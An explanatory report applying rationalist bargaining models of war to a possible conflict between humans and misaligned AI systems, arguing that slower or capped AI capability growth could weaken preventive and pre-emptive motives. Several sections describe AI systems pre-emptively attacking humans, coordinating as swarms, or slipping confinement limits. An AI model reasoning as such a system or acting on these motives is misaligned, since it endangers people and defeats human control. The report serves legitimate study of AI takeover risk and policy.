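# Slowing or smoothing the growth of AI capabilities to reduce motives for preventive conflict

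## Why a fast rise in AI power could give both sides a reason to fight early

Some writers on AI safety propose slowing the growth of AI capabilities, or spreading it more evenly over time, to lower the risk of violent conflict between humans and AI systems. They draw on the study of war between states. A state that expects to be much weaker in ten years may prefer to fight today, while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a preventive motive. If AI systems gain power quickly, humans may be in the position of that declining state, and the AI systems may expect them to attack early.

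### Why war needs explaining

Both sides know before a war starts that it will kill people and destroy property. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made their decision to fight anyway the central puzzle of the subject. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why a side that expected to gain from fighting could not gain more from a deal.

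A small model, in the version that Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses, makes the point exact. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, B wins all of it with probability 1 − p, and the war destroys a fraction d of its value. A side's chance of winning is what "power" means in these models. A expects p(1 − d) from war, so it will refuse any smaller share. B expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will refuse any deal that leaves it with less, which means that A can get at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). That works out to p(1 − d) + d. Both sides therefore prefer to war any share for A between

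p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is d, exactly what war would have destroyed, and that saving is the bargaining surplus.

Say that A has a 30% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A expects 0.24 from fighting and B expects 0.56. Any share for A between 0.24 and 0.44 leaves both better off than war, and at 0.34 each side gets 0.10 more than it would by fighting. Raising A's chance to 70% moves the range up, to between 0.56 and 0.76, but does not shrink it. (Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to humans and AI systems but gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d). That is B's payoff from war and not a share for A. For two evenly matched sides it would reduce the range to a single point.)

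The result rests on fairly weak assumptions. Fearon assumes that the sides don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the disputed thing can be divided, or at least that side payments are possible. Powell drops both requirements. Two sides in dispute over something they cannot split could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the damage, and both would prefer it to fighting. This matters for AI because some of the likely disputes look all-or-nothing, such as whether humans may switch a system off. On Powell's account, such disputes are hard to settle because it is difficult to hold the loser of the lottery to the result, not because the disputed thing cannot be divided.

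### How a deal both sides want can still fail

The bargaining range can disappear when the two sides disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning while B thinks A's chance is 30%, A will demand at least 0.56 and B will concede at most 0.44. Fearon points out that talking may not close the gap, because each side gains from exaggerating its strength. Goldstein expects this problem to be severe between humans and AI systems, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and there is no record of earlier wars to go by. But the problem can arise even if AI capabilities don't grow, and the case for slower growth rests mainly on a different mechanism.

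That mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a deal exists that both sides prefer to fighting, but one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger. In a version of the example above with no disagreement, both sides know that A's chance of winning is 30% this year and will be 70% from next year on. They have something worth 1 to divide in each of the next ten years. A war now would settle who gets it for all ten years, but would destroy a fifth of its value each year.

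If they fight now, B expects 0.56 a year, or 5.6 in total, and A expects a total of 2.4. A deal that gave A 0.34 every year would be worth 6.6 to B and 3.4 to A, so both would prefer it to fighting. But from the second year A could get 0.56 a year by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 0.34. B can foresee this, so the most A can credibly offer is everything in the first year and 0.44 a year afterwards, for a total of 4.96. B expects 5.6 from attacking at once, so it does better by attacking.

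The same shift would not have to lead to war if the future lasted only three years. B would expect 1.68 from fighting and could get as much as 1.88 by waiting, so A could offer B enough to keep the peace. Whether peace holds depends on how large the shift in power is relative to what the two sides save by not fighting, which Powell states as a general condition.

Nobody in this example misjudges anything or is especially aggressive, and B doesn't need to fear a later attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown. Similarly, humans would have a preventive motive against an AI system if they expected to bargain with it later from a much worse position, even if they didn't believe it planned to exterminate them.

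Fearon also argues that a rising side can gain by limiting its own new strength, because doing so may spare it an attack. Suppose A could reliably stop at a 50% chance of winning. B could then count on up to 0.6 a year after the first year, or 6.4 in total, and would no longer want the war. The argument for slower or capped AI growth starts from this observation. It also depends on the limit being reliable, and a promise to stop growing is another promise that the rising side may later want to break.

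### Preventive and pre-emptive motives

People often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably, but they describe different motives for war. Levy (2011), in *Preventive War*, defines prevention as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in power. A side with this motive wants war now because it fears worse terms, or a worse war, some years later. Pre-emption responds to an attack that a side believes to be imminent. That side does not want war but thinks it has no choice, so it strikes first to gain the advantage.

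Fearon illustrates the pre-emptive case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to an open gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone if a sheriff enforced the agreement, but without one, neither can trust the other to keep it. The danger depends on how much striking first helps. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, as above, then in Powell's version no division of the prize is safe from a surprise attack when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first.

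Powell treats both motives as forms of one commitment problem, because a side that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. The distinction still matters when considering slower growth as a remedy. Slower growth reduces the future decline in relative power that motivates preventive attacks, but it doesn't directly reduce the value of a surprise attack, which could stay high even if AI capabilities stopped growing.

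Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than of preventive wars as a type, because he can think of no war that this motive was sufficient to cause by itself. A strong preventive motive makes war more likely, but it is not enough to predict one.

### Who the two sides are

The declining side here is humanity, or the human authorities able to act against AI systems, and the rising side is AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones. For humans, fighting would include trying to shut these systems down or contain them by force. For the AI systems, it might mean cyberattacks, drone attacks or biological weapons, all of which Goldstein says systems of roughly human ability could probably use.

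The human-AI case is easy to confuse with one between states, in which a state that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead through AI may think of attacking first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use such a lead to trample them. In the human-AI case, the AI is itself a party to the dispute, with its own aims, rather than a source of one state's power.

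Humans, then, would have a preventive motive, and the AI systems could have a pre-emptive one. A side whose chances improve every year ought to wait, and make concessions in the meantime, unless it has some other reason to fight early. Goldstein argues that it may have one, because it may foresee the declining side's attack and strike first. This pre-emptive motive arises from the other side's preventive motive. Levy says historians have neglected it, since most case studies look at the attacker and leave out whether the rising state feared an attack or thought of forestalling one. He does mention that German leaders before the First World War worried about a repeat of Britain's 1807 attack on the Danish fleet.

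*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the mutual suspicion as a simple game. Humans choose between trusting an AI system and pre-empting it, and the system chooses between cooperating and fighting. The paper compares this to a security dilemma with one peaceful outcome and one violent one, in which expectations help determine which occurs. Once the system's incentive to confront humans passes a threshold, only the violent outcome remains stable. One thing that can raise that incentive is the expectation of a human attack.

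Goldstein restricts his argument to AI systems with three features, and the argument depends heavily on this restriction.

The argument applies only if such systems have goals that conflict with those of humans. Goldstein thinks this is likely because companies want systems that pursue goals over long periods, and nobody yet knows how to give a system exactly the goals its designers intend. He adds that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and autonomy, which humans may not want to give up. If developers built systems that shared human goals, this conflict would not arise, and slower growth would not be needed to prevent it.

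The systems must also reason strategically, predicting what others will do and planning around it. A system that could not foresee a human attack would have no reason to pre-empt one.

Finally, the AI systems' power must fall within a wide middle range. Much weaker systems pose little danger. The model no longer applies to much stronger ones, because they would lose almost nothing in a war and would have little reason to bargain; Goldstein compares them to humans who step on ant-hills. The argument therefore applies only while AI systems are in the middle range. The faster they cross it, the larger the shift in power that humans can foresee, and the less time either side has to work out a settlement.

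Treating the conflict as one between two sides, with a single number p, assumes that the AI systems can act together to some degree. Goldstein allows for many arrangements, from one very capable agent to a swarm of identical copies or a government of different systems, and he notes that a loosely organised guerrilla war would be enough. He argues that the structure of the game matters more than the make-up of the players. This argument is convincing for a swarm of copies with one aim, but less so for a mixed population of systems built by rival companies, some of which might side with humans. Goldstein also suggests using a variety of designs to make joint action by AI systems harder. Humans are divided too, since companies and states compete to build systems they may come to fear.

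### Slowing, smoothing and capping

Levy distinguishes several features of a power shift that people tend to conflate. The larger the expected shift, the greater the incentive to fight now. Speed may also matter, because leaders who are unsure how far a rival will rise treat the pace as a clue, and because a fast shift leaves less time to find allies or reach an accommodation. Power can also increase in steps, as in 1904, when Japan feared that the completion of the trans-Siberian railway would raise Russian strength in East Asia all at once.

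The proposals for AI are similar. Suppose that without intervention the AI side's chance of winning would rise from 30% to 70% in four years, with almost all of the increase coming in one jump in the third year. Slowing would make the rise take longer, for instance twelve years. Smoothing would replace the jump with smaller steps, but the chance would still reach 70%, possibly in the same four years. Capping would keep the chance from ever exceeding some limit, such as 50%. A developer could do any of these without the others, so growth that is slow on average could still include a dangerous jump, and a smooth rise could still end with one side dominant.

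Writers do not always separate slowing from smoothing. In his summary, Goldstein writes of capping *improvements* in AI capabilities, and he later writes of limiting growth rates, which this report calls slowing. He would also rule out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make the next AI systems more capable. That would remove one likely source of both fast growth and sudden jumps.

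A cap can apply to training or to deployment. Developers can avoid training systems above a certain capability, or they can train them but limit how many copies run and whether those copies can spend money, reach the internet or control machinery. Power in the bargaining model is the chance of winning a fight, so a very capable system under close confinement may have little power. But the capability still exists. If somebody lifts the restrictions, or the system gets around them, power could shift in a single step, which smoothing is supposed to avoid. A limit on training avoids this risk but gives up any good the system might have done.

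The claim is that slower, steadier or capped growth in AI capability would keep the shift in power between humans and AI systems small compared with the losses both avoid by not fighting. Humans would then have less reason to attack early, and AI systems would have less reason to strike first in anticipation. The two main objections are that competition between developers and between states makes a slowdown hard to sustain, and that delay can favour the side that is already stronger.

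## Formal models: why small shifts in power can be settled without fighting

A rising side can usually compensate a declining one for a loss of power that is small compared with what war would destroy. Powell gives an exact condition under which no compensation is enough. An earlier model by Fearon covers a seemingly harder case, in which every concession makes the other side stronger. War need not occur in that case either, although one side can eventually lose everything through peaceful concessions.

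### The most a rising side can promise

In Powell's model, two sides divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in every period, with no final period. They can agree on how to share this period's benefits, but they can't commit to how they will share later ones. Either side can use force to lock in a share of the whole future flow, but doing so destroys part of the flow. The share that each side could lock in changes over time.

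Each side values later benefits less than present ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a side gives to next period's benefits relative to this period's, so benefits two periods away have weight δ², and so on. The whole flow is then worth V = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.95, V is 20.

As before, A is the rising side and B the declining side. A's chance of winning is p now and p′ in the next period, and war destroys a fraction d of all benefits from then on. If B fights now, it expects

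(1 − p)(1 − d)V.

B will refuse any deal worth less than this. The next step is to find the most that A can offer. In the current period A can give up everything, which is worth 1 to B. From the next period on, A could get p′(1 − d)V by fighting, so B would not believe a promise that left A with less than that. A can credibly promise the rest. Seen from today, B can therefore count on at most

1 + δ[V − p′(1 − d)V].

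B attacks if fighting is worth more to it than this. Since 1 + δV is just V, the comparison simplifies, and after subtracting A's own present war payoff from both sides Powell arrives at his condition:

δp′(1 − d)V − p(1 − d)V > V − [p(1 − d)V + (1 − p)(1 − d)V].

The left side is the power shift, measured as the growth in what A could get by fighting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, now counted over the whole future. Bargaining fails when the shift in one period is larger than the surplus. Dividing through by (1 − d)V gives a form that is easier to use:

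δp′ − p > d/(1 − d).

For very patient sides, with δ close to 1, the left side is simply the change in A's chance of winning, and the condition becomes

shift × (1 − d) > d.

The left side is what B gains by fighting before the shift instead of after it, and the right side is what the fight costs.

The threshold rises quickly with the share of the benefits that war destroys. By this formula, patient sides are certain to fight over a shift of more than 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the benefits, 25 points if it destroys a fifth, and 50 points if it destroys a third. If war destroys half or more, no single shift is large enough. Impatience raises the threshold further, because a side that cares less about the future cares less about its own decline. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits and A starts at 20%, the threshold is about 27 points at a discount factor of 0.95 and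 36 points at 0.8. Powell's data on the great powers give some idea of how often states come near such thresholds.

The derivation uses only what each side could secure by force. It doesn't matter who makes the offers or in what order, so when the condition holds, no bargaining procedure can prevent conflict. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) proves this for a wide class of games. If every peaceful path includes a period in which the expected shift exceeds the surplus, then every equilibrium involves wasteful conflict. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

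The argument also applies to conflicts within states. In a model by Acemoglu and Robinson that Powell discusses, a rich elite that has lost power can stage a coup with little loss during an economic crisis but not in normal times. The poor majority would like to buy the elite off with several years of low taxes, but the majority will have no reason to keep taxes low once the crisis passes, so the elite stages the coup during the crisis. Fearon explains some long civil wars in a similar way: rebels fight when the government is temporarily weak because they expect it to recover and withdraw its concessions. These are also models, so they don't confirm Powell's condition, but they show that a side about to lose a brief advantage can have the same motive to fight as one in long-term decline.

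### The same rise over one, two and three years

An invented example, calculated with Powell's formulas, shows the difference time makes. War destroys 20% of the benefits, the discount factor is 0.95 a year, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If B fights at the start, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8.

If the whole rise takes one year, δp′ − p is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.275. This exceeds d/(1 − d) = 0.25, so the condition holds and B attacks. A can give B everything in the first year and at most 12 from then on, which is worth 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4 today, less than the 12.8 B can get by fighting.

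| Length of the rise | Yearly step | Largest yearly δp′ − p (threshold 0.25) | Most B can get in peace | B's payoff from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.30 | 0.275 | 12.40 | 12.80 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.133 | 12.78 | 12.80 |
| 3 years | 0.10 | 0.085 | 13.14 | 12.80 |

If the shift in power is spread over three years, no yearly step comes near the threshold, and there is a deal that B prefers to war. B gets everything for three years and 0.6 a year after that. The deal is worth 13.14 to B and 6.86 to A, which could expect only 3.2 from a war at the start. A has no reason to break the deal, because in each year the rest of it is worth at least as much to A as fighting.

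In the two-year case, neither step meets Powell's condition, yet B still does slightly better by attacking. The condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. War is certain if the shift in any one period exceeds the surplus, but a series of smaller shifts may also add up to enough to cause war, as Colin Krainin later showed for long-term shifts in general. In this example, the slower rise keeps the peace because A has more years to compensate B before A grows strong. Dividing the one-year rise into twelve monthly steps would make each step tiny but leave B with the same 12.4.

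The three-year deal also depends on B doing well in the bargaining even after A has grown stronger. If A can instead make take-it-or-leave-it offers every year, then once it is strong it will leave B with no more than B could get by fighting, and B knows this in advance. If B accepts even the first step of 0.1, it gets at most 1 this year and then a position worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 next year, for a total of 11.64 today. B would rather fight now for 12.8. With A setting the terms, B will tolerate a first step of only about 0.024, so a rise in equal steps would have to take thirteen years to avoid war. Powell makes the general point that a side with more bargaining power gets more of the surplus and so can tolerate a larger shift against it. How slowly power must shift to avoid war therefore depends heavily on which side can dictate terms, and a side that is gaining power may well be gaining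 that ability too.

So far A's power has grown by itself, and B could stop it only by going to war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* presents a different view, by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, in which A's power comes from military investments that take time to produce results. If B can fully observe these investments, A knows that investing would bring an attack before it brought any benefit, so it doesn't invest and the shift in power never happens. War therefore requires uncertainty about whether a shift is under way, and a state that wants a large shift has good reason to hide it. Iran has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful, and would do so whether or not that was true. On this argument, making a rise in power visible early could prevent a war even if the rise would have been fast.

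### When each concession makes the other side stronger

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) looks at shifts in power that come from the bargaining itself. Two states, A and B, bargain over territory, which supplies the resources for war. In each period A announces a new division, and B either accepts it or goes to war to reverse it. If B fights at once, A's chance of winning depends on what A held in the previous period, since A has not had time to turn its new land into military strength. If B accepts, A enters the next period stronger.

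Fearon proves that the model has only one equilibrium and that no war occurs in it, even though B knows that every concession encourages A to make a larger demand. The proof assumes that A's chance of winning changes continuously with its territory, that the sides can divide the territory as finely as they like, and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. If B accepts a demand, it gets another period of peace with the territory it has left, but it is weaker in the next period. When the demand is small enough, the peace is worth at least as much to B as the strength it loses. A does best to demand exactly the amount that leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting.

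In the simplest version, A's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Suppose the whole territory yields 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. Suppose also that war reduces each side's payoff by 2. At an even split, B expects 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from war. If A demands a share of 0.52, B keeps 0.48 this period and could still fight in the next one for 0.48 × 10 − 2 = 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today. Accepting is therefore worth 0.48 + 2.52 = 3, the same as fighting now, and B accepts. In the next period, A can take another 0.02 by the same reasoning.

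Fearon's formula for each slice is c(1 − δ)², where c is B's cost of war. On that formula B loses 0.02 a period and has nothing left after 25 periods, without any fighting. (It would probably happen sooner. Once B is down to a fifth of the territory, it expects 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 from war, so it has no reason to resist a demand for all the rest, and would be gone in the sixteenth period.)

Over this whole sequence B gets a value of 3, the same as it would have got from fighting at the start, while keeping half the territory for ever would have been worth 5. A gets all the savings from peace. B does resist harder than it would if territory had no military use. Without that use, A could take 0.2 at once and would then demand nothing more. Here B would need ten periods to give up as much in slices of 0.02, but A's demands never stop.

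Slower AI growth could prevent war without preserving a tolerable position for the declining side. That side could accept every step in its decline because each is too small to fight over, and end up with nothing.

### Where the concessions stop

Whether the concessions end before one side disappears depends mainly on how strongly territory affects the chance of winning. Fearon describes this with a slope, b, the number of percentage points A's chance of winning rises for each extra percentage point of territory around an even split. The case above has a slope of 1. The slope is higher when offence is dominant, so that a small gain in resources brings a large gain in the chance of winning, and lower when defence is dominant.

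Under defence dominance, almost any starting point leads to the same stable division, in which A's share is

½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b).

With a slope of 0.5 and the same numbers as before, A ends up with 0.9 of the territory. B survives, but it is hard to call this a balance of power. If both sides are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, A ends up with only 0.54. Concessions stop because B's power falls more slowly than its holdings. As B gives up territory, its chance of winning a war rises relative to what it would keep in peace, until it would rather fight than give up more.

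With a slope of 2, under offence dominance, the formula gives a share of 0.3 for A, but this is now a tipping point. If A starts even slightly above it, each gain leads to further gains until A holds all the territory. If A starts below it, A has to make one concession after another to keep B from attacking, until A is down to a fifth of the territory. At that point, B would lose as much as it gained from a war to take the rest. The more patient both sides are, the smaller this remainder becomes.

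Fearon shows that this contrast doesn't depend on A's right to make the demands. It holds for any bargaining procedure in which either side can fight in every period, under some conditions. The main ones are that each side would prefer war to some possible divisions and that territory moves in only one direction over time. When the slope is exactly 1, however, neither side would ever choose war over keeping the present division forever, so B is slowly eliminated only because A makes the demands. Under other bargaining rules, the same two states might never move from an even split.

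### Sudden jumps in power

The peaceful result breaks down if a small concession can abruptly change the chance of winning. Fearon's example is two states, A and B, with a river halfway between their capitals. Each state is hard to conquer while it controls its own bank, but is almost certain to lose a war once it loses that bank. Suppose A is somewhat better at turning territory into military strength, so with the border on the river it has a better than even chance of winning and would rather fight than keep the border there. A strip of land on B's side might satisfy A. But once A holds the strip, it can take the rest of B's territory, and it can't commit not to. B would therefore do better to fight while it still holds its bank.

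The same problem can arise if the sides can divide the disputed thing into only a few pieces, because then even the smallest concession is large. Fearon finds that patient states keep the existing division and avoid war when they are roughly equal or when one is far larger, because in both cases neither side would rather fight than keep what it has. War occurs when power is moderately out of balance, because one side would rather fight than keep its present share and the other would rather fight than make even the smallest concession. The dissatisfied side is the larger one under offence dominance and the smaller one under defence dominance.

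In Fearon's version, a jump in power of any size can cause war if both sides are patient enough. This would undermine attempts to keep the peace by smoothing growth, because no real process is perfectly smooth. Powell shows that the result depends on Fearon's treating the cost of war as fixed. A fixed cost of 2 is a fifth of the value of all the territory when the discount factor is 0.9, but only a fiftieth when it is 0.99. As the sides become more patient, the cost of war becomes so small relative to the value of the territory that almost any loss is worth fighting to prevent.

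Powell assumes instead that war destroys a fixed fraction, d, of the benefits. Patience then no longer makes the losses from war relatively small, and only a jump in power of at least d/(1 − d) ensures war. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, this threshold is again 25 percentage points. This assumption seems better for a war that does lasting damage, and it makes the peaceful result much less fragile.

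Powell's threshold does not make small jumps safe in every case, because it applies only when the side facing the loss makes the offers. If the side that wants more makes them, it takes the whole surplus, and a jump of any size can lead to war when both sides are patient. Powell refutes the claim that small jumps are dangerous regardless of who has the bargaining power.

### Why speed matters when the future is uncertain

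In both models, the two sides know exactly how power will change. Real leaders don't know this, so the speed of a shift may matter more to them than it does in the models.

If states judge how far a rival will rise by how fast it is rising, as Levy suggests, slower growth could reassure them and weaken the preventive motive, even if the rival ended up just as powerful. They might be wrong to feel reassured, though, if the slow rise went on for long enough.

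The models also leave out most of what Levy says about time. In them, the sides have no potential allies to seek and can strike a new deal in every period without delay, so a fast shift in power doesn't cut short any search for alternatives to war.

Levy also expects a shift to be more dangerous if leaders believe it is permanent. He notes that British appeasement in the mid-1930s rested largely on a belief that Germany's gains in relative power would be temporary. He thinks limited shifts are most likely to trigger an attack when they cross an important military threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Crossing such a threshold is close to the jump in the formal models, where the change in the chance of winning matters, not the amount of new equipment.

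These are hypotheses. Levy writes only that speed "might also be important", and says that research on preventive war has produced a collection of separate hypotheses more than a developed theory. Still, his two points about speed don't depend on Powell's formula, and would apply even to shifts well below its threshold.

### Reasons to fight when power is steady

War can also pay when the balance between the two sides is not changing at all. Powell describes two such cases.

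The first comes from politics within one side. Suppose that a governing faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90% chance if its state fights and wins. Whichever faction is in power takes nine-tenths of what the state has and leaves a tenth to its opponents. If the state has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the governing faction needs a settlement that gives its state at least 0.656 of the prize, while the other state will concede at most 0.6. No peaceful division satisfies both, although many would if each state acted as a single actor. The opposition would gain from promising the governing faction more than a tenth after a change of power, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise. Because the shift in power here is between factions, slowing the rival state's growth would not help.

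In the second case, staying ready for war is expensive. In most bargaining models, fighting is expensive but keeping an army is free. Suppose instead that two patient sides together spend a quarter of their combined resources each year on deterring each other, and that a war would destroy a fifth of those resources. Peace leaves three-quarters of the total for other uses, while a victor with no enemy left would have four-fifths. At least one side would then prefer to fight, even if neither could gain an advantage by arming first.

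In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack. But he wrote that if it had to do so indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Slowing the rise of a rival's power does not remove this motive for war. If both sides stay on guard for as long as the rise continues, slowing it makes them pay for longer.

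## Formal models: when slower growth is not enough and a ceiling is

Powell's condition compares each period only with the next, so it misses shifts that build up over several periods, as in the two-year example above. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) lets power change over any number of periods and finds a broader condition under which war is certain. This condition implies that slower growth does little to prevent war when both sides care about the distant future. A permanent ceiling on power does more to prevent it, though not under every bargaining procedure.

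### Adding up a long rise

Krainin's condition adds what B could get by fighting now to what A could get by fighting later, at whichever date is best for A, discounted to the present. War follows if the sum exceeds everything there is to divide. Write p₀ for A's chance of winning now and pₜ for its chance t years from now. In the notation used for Powell's model, war is certain if

(1 − p₀)(1 − d)V + max δᵗpₜ(1 − d)V > V,

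where "max" picks the future date that makes the term largest.

The reasoning is short. A can always wait until year t and fight then, so no peaceful deal can leave A with less than that option is worth today. B can have at most the rest of V. If B could get more by fighting now, it fights. Dividing through by (1 − d)V gives

max δᵗpₜ − p₀ > d/(1 − d).

If A's best date is next year, this is Powell's condition again.

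In the earlier example, A's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and war destroys a fifth of the benefits, so the threshold is 0.25. At a discount factor of 0.95, a two-year rise gives 0.9025 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.251, which is just enough to make war certain. A three-year rise gives 0.229, which is too low to make war certain. But at a discount factor of 0.99, even a ten-year rise gives 0.252, so war is still certain.

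Krainin shows that even a slow rise in power can cause war if it goes on long enough, so the safety of a gradual rise can depend on where it ends. Earlier formal work had mostly attributed the danger to rapid shifts. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) counts Powell's 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power* among the works that explain war by such shifts. Krainin presents his result as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, which emphasises long-term shifts in power between states.

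War may also come after a delay. Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.2 for nineteen years and then jumps to 0.5 in the twentieth. B has no reason to fight at first, because the jump is far away and both sides gain from sharing the benefits in the meantime. But in the nineteenth year, B is in the same position as in the one-year rise, so it attacks. A long pause in AI growth that ended in a jump could likewise postpone a war without preventing it.

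### Patience, and why a ceiling is different

The table shows the longest steady rise that still makes war certain, if A starts at 0.2 and war destroys a fifth of the benefits.

| Yearly discount factor | Rise to 0.45 | Rise to 0.5 | Rise to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | none | none | 5 years |
| 0.95 | none | 2 years | 11 years |
| 0.98 | none | 5 years | 28 years |
| 0.99 | none | 10 years | 57 years |

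Time enters the condition only through the discount factor, so in this model slowing works only because the sides are impatient. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, a side gives half weight to benefits about 14 years away; with 0.99, it gives half weight to benefits about 69 years away. The more patient the sides are, the slower the rise has to be, and no speed is slow enough for every degree of patience.

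A slow rise gives A more years to compensate B, but patient sides care little about a few good years compared with everything that follows. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, the whole future is worth 100. If A gave B all the benefits for ten years and 0.6 a year after that, B would get 63.8, slightly less than the 64 it could get by fighting at the start. The ten good years contribute only 9.6 of the 63.8.

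A ceiling limits the permanent part of B's loss. War destroys a fifth of the benefits, so if A's chance of winning never exceeds 0.45, A can never expect more than 0.36 a year from fighting. It can therefore credibly leave B with 0.64 a year for ever. B would expect the same amount from fighting at the start, when its chance of winning is 0.8. B can also collect extra concessions while A is still rising, so there is always a deal that B prefers to war, however patient the sides are.

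In general, the highest ceiling at which the condition is never met is p₀ + d/(1 − d), which is A's present chance of winning plus Powell's threshold for patient sides. If war destroyed a tenth of the benefits, the ceiling in this example would have to be about 0.31. If it destroyed a third, a ceiling of 0.7 would be low enough. Setting a ceiling requires some idea of how destructive a war would be and how strong A already is, but not of how patient anybody is. The formula gives a ceiling on A's chance of winning, while a developer or a government can only limit things like the size of training runs or the number of copies in use. Nobody has a reliable way to convert those into a chance of winning, so an AI cap based on this formula would need a wide margin for error.

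A ceiling is also less useful if A becomes weaker for a while. Suppose A's chance fell from 0.2 to 0.15 and both sides expected it to recover to the ceiling of 0.45. The gap would be 0.30, and a patient B would have a reason to attack during the dip. Humans could have a similar reason to attack if they found a way to disable many AI systems but expected the advantage to last only a few years.

As with Powell's condition, a rise that doesn't meet Krainin's may still end in war. This can happen with a temporary ceiling. Suppose A rises to 0.45 within a year, stays there until the nineteenth year and jumps to 0.8 in the twentieth, with a discount factor of 0.95. The condition isn't met at the start, because the jump is too far off and 0.45 is not high enough by itself. But the jump makes war certain by the nineteenth year, and that war would destroy some of the benefits A could have used to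 compensate B. Allowing for this loss, B can get at most about 11.7 by waiting and 12.8 by fighting at once, so it attacks immediately, nineteen years before the jump. An AI cap would therefore remove the preventive motive only if humans believed that it would last, or that whatever replaced it would let power rise gradually.

### Who sets the terms

The argument for a ceiling of 0.45 also assumes that B can keep most of what the two sides save by not fighting. If A makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, B will get no more than its payoff from war. Once A has reached the ceiling, that payoff is 0.44 a year, compared with the 0.64 a year B could have had by fighting at the start. Under this bargaining rule, even a rise that stops at 0.45 has to be slow. In equal yearly steps, it must take 11 years at a discount factor of 0.95 and 55 years at 0.99.

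Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, find the same dependence on patience in a model of alliances. Two states try to form an alliance against a third, which can be called B. Each year their attempt succeeds with probability r, and until it does, B can block it by going to war. The alliance would lower B's yearly payoff from war from w to w′. One of the allies makes all the offers, and before the alliance takes effect it can give B at most the whole of that year's benefits. This is enough to keep the peace if

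r ≤ (1 − δ)(1 − w)/[δ(w − w′)].

To compare this with the earlier example, let w be 0.64 and w′ be 0.40, which are B's yearly payoffs from fighting when A has a 20% and a 50% chance of winning. The alliance's chance of taking effect each year can then be at most 7.9% if the discount factor is 0.95, and at most 1.5% if it is 0.99. Limiting the size of the shift has the same problem. If the attempt has an even chance of succeeding each year, the alliance can lower B's yearly payoff from fighting by at most 0.038 at a discount factor of 0.95, and by at most 0.007 at 0.99. As patience increases, the safe speed and size both shrink towards zero.

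The advantage of a ceiling over slow growth depends on how the two sides divide later gains. If AI systems at the ceiling could dictate terms to humans, patient humans might still prefer to fight before the systems reached it. A ceiling would do more for peace if humans also kept some control over the terms of later settlements.

Benson and Smith's model also implies that a moderate slowdown could be worse than none, because it would give B longer to act without making the shift tolerable. When r is above the safe limit, B attacks as soon as an attempt fails, so the probability of war is 1 − r. With the numbers above and a discount factor of 0.95, an alliance with a 90% chance of taking effect in the first year brings a 10% risk of war. At a 50% chance, the risk is 50%, and at 10% it is 90%. The risk drops to zero only when the chance falls below 7.9%.

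This result comes from the order of moves. The allies get one attempt before B can respond, so if they succeed quickly, B has nothing left to prevent. In Powell's and Krainin's models, B can attack before power begins to shift, so a fast rise does not protect A in this way. Which assumption fits AI better would depend on how early humans could recognise and act on a dangerous rise.

The allies often gain from restraint. When the shift is only a little too large for a peaceful bargain, Benson and Smith prove that both allies do better with a weaker alliance that doesn't provoke B. They report similar limits in the 1990 negotiations over German unification. The Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO under a settlement that limited the number of NATO troops, gave Soviet troops time to withdraw, and included large loans to the Soviet Union. But the proof covers only shifts just above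 the safe size. If the possible gain is large enough, the allies may prefer to take the risk.

### Bargaining over power itself

In most of these models, A can offer B a share of the benefits but cannot offer to become less powerful. Fearon had suggested that A might make such an offer, but he had not proved when it would work. Chadefaux asks why A wouldn't make it, and lets the two sides negotiate over military capabilities as well as benefits. Each offer proposes a division of both, and the division of capabilities determines each side's chance of winning in the next period.

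This basic model has two periods, and both sides know everything relevant. Every equilibrium in it is peaceful, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

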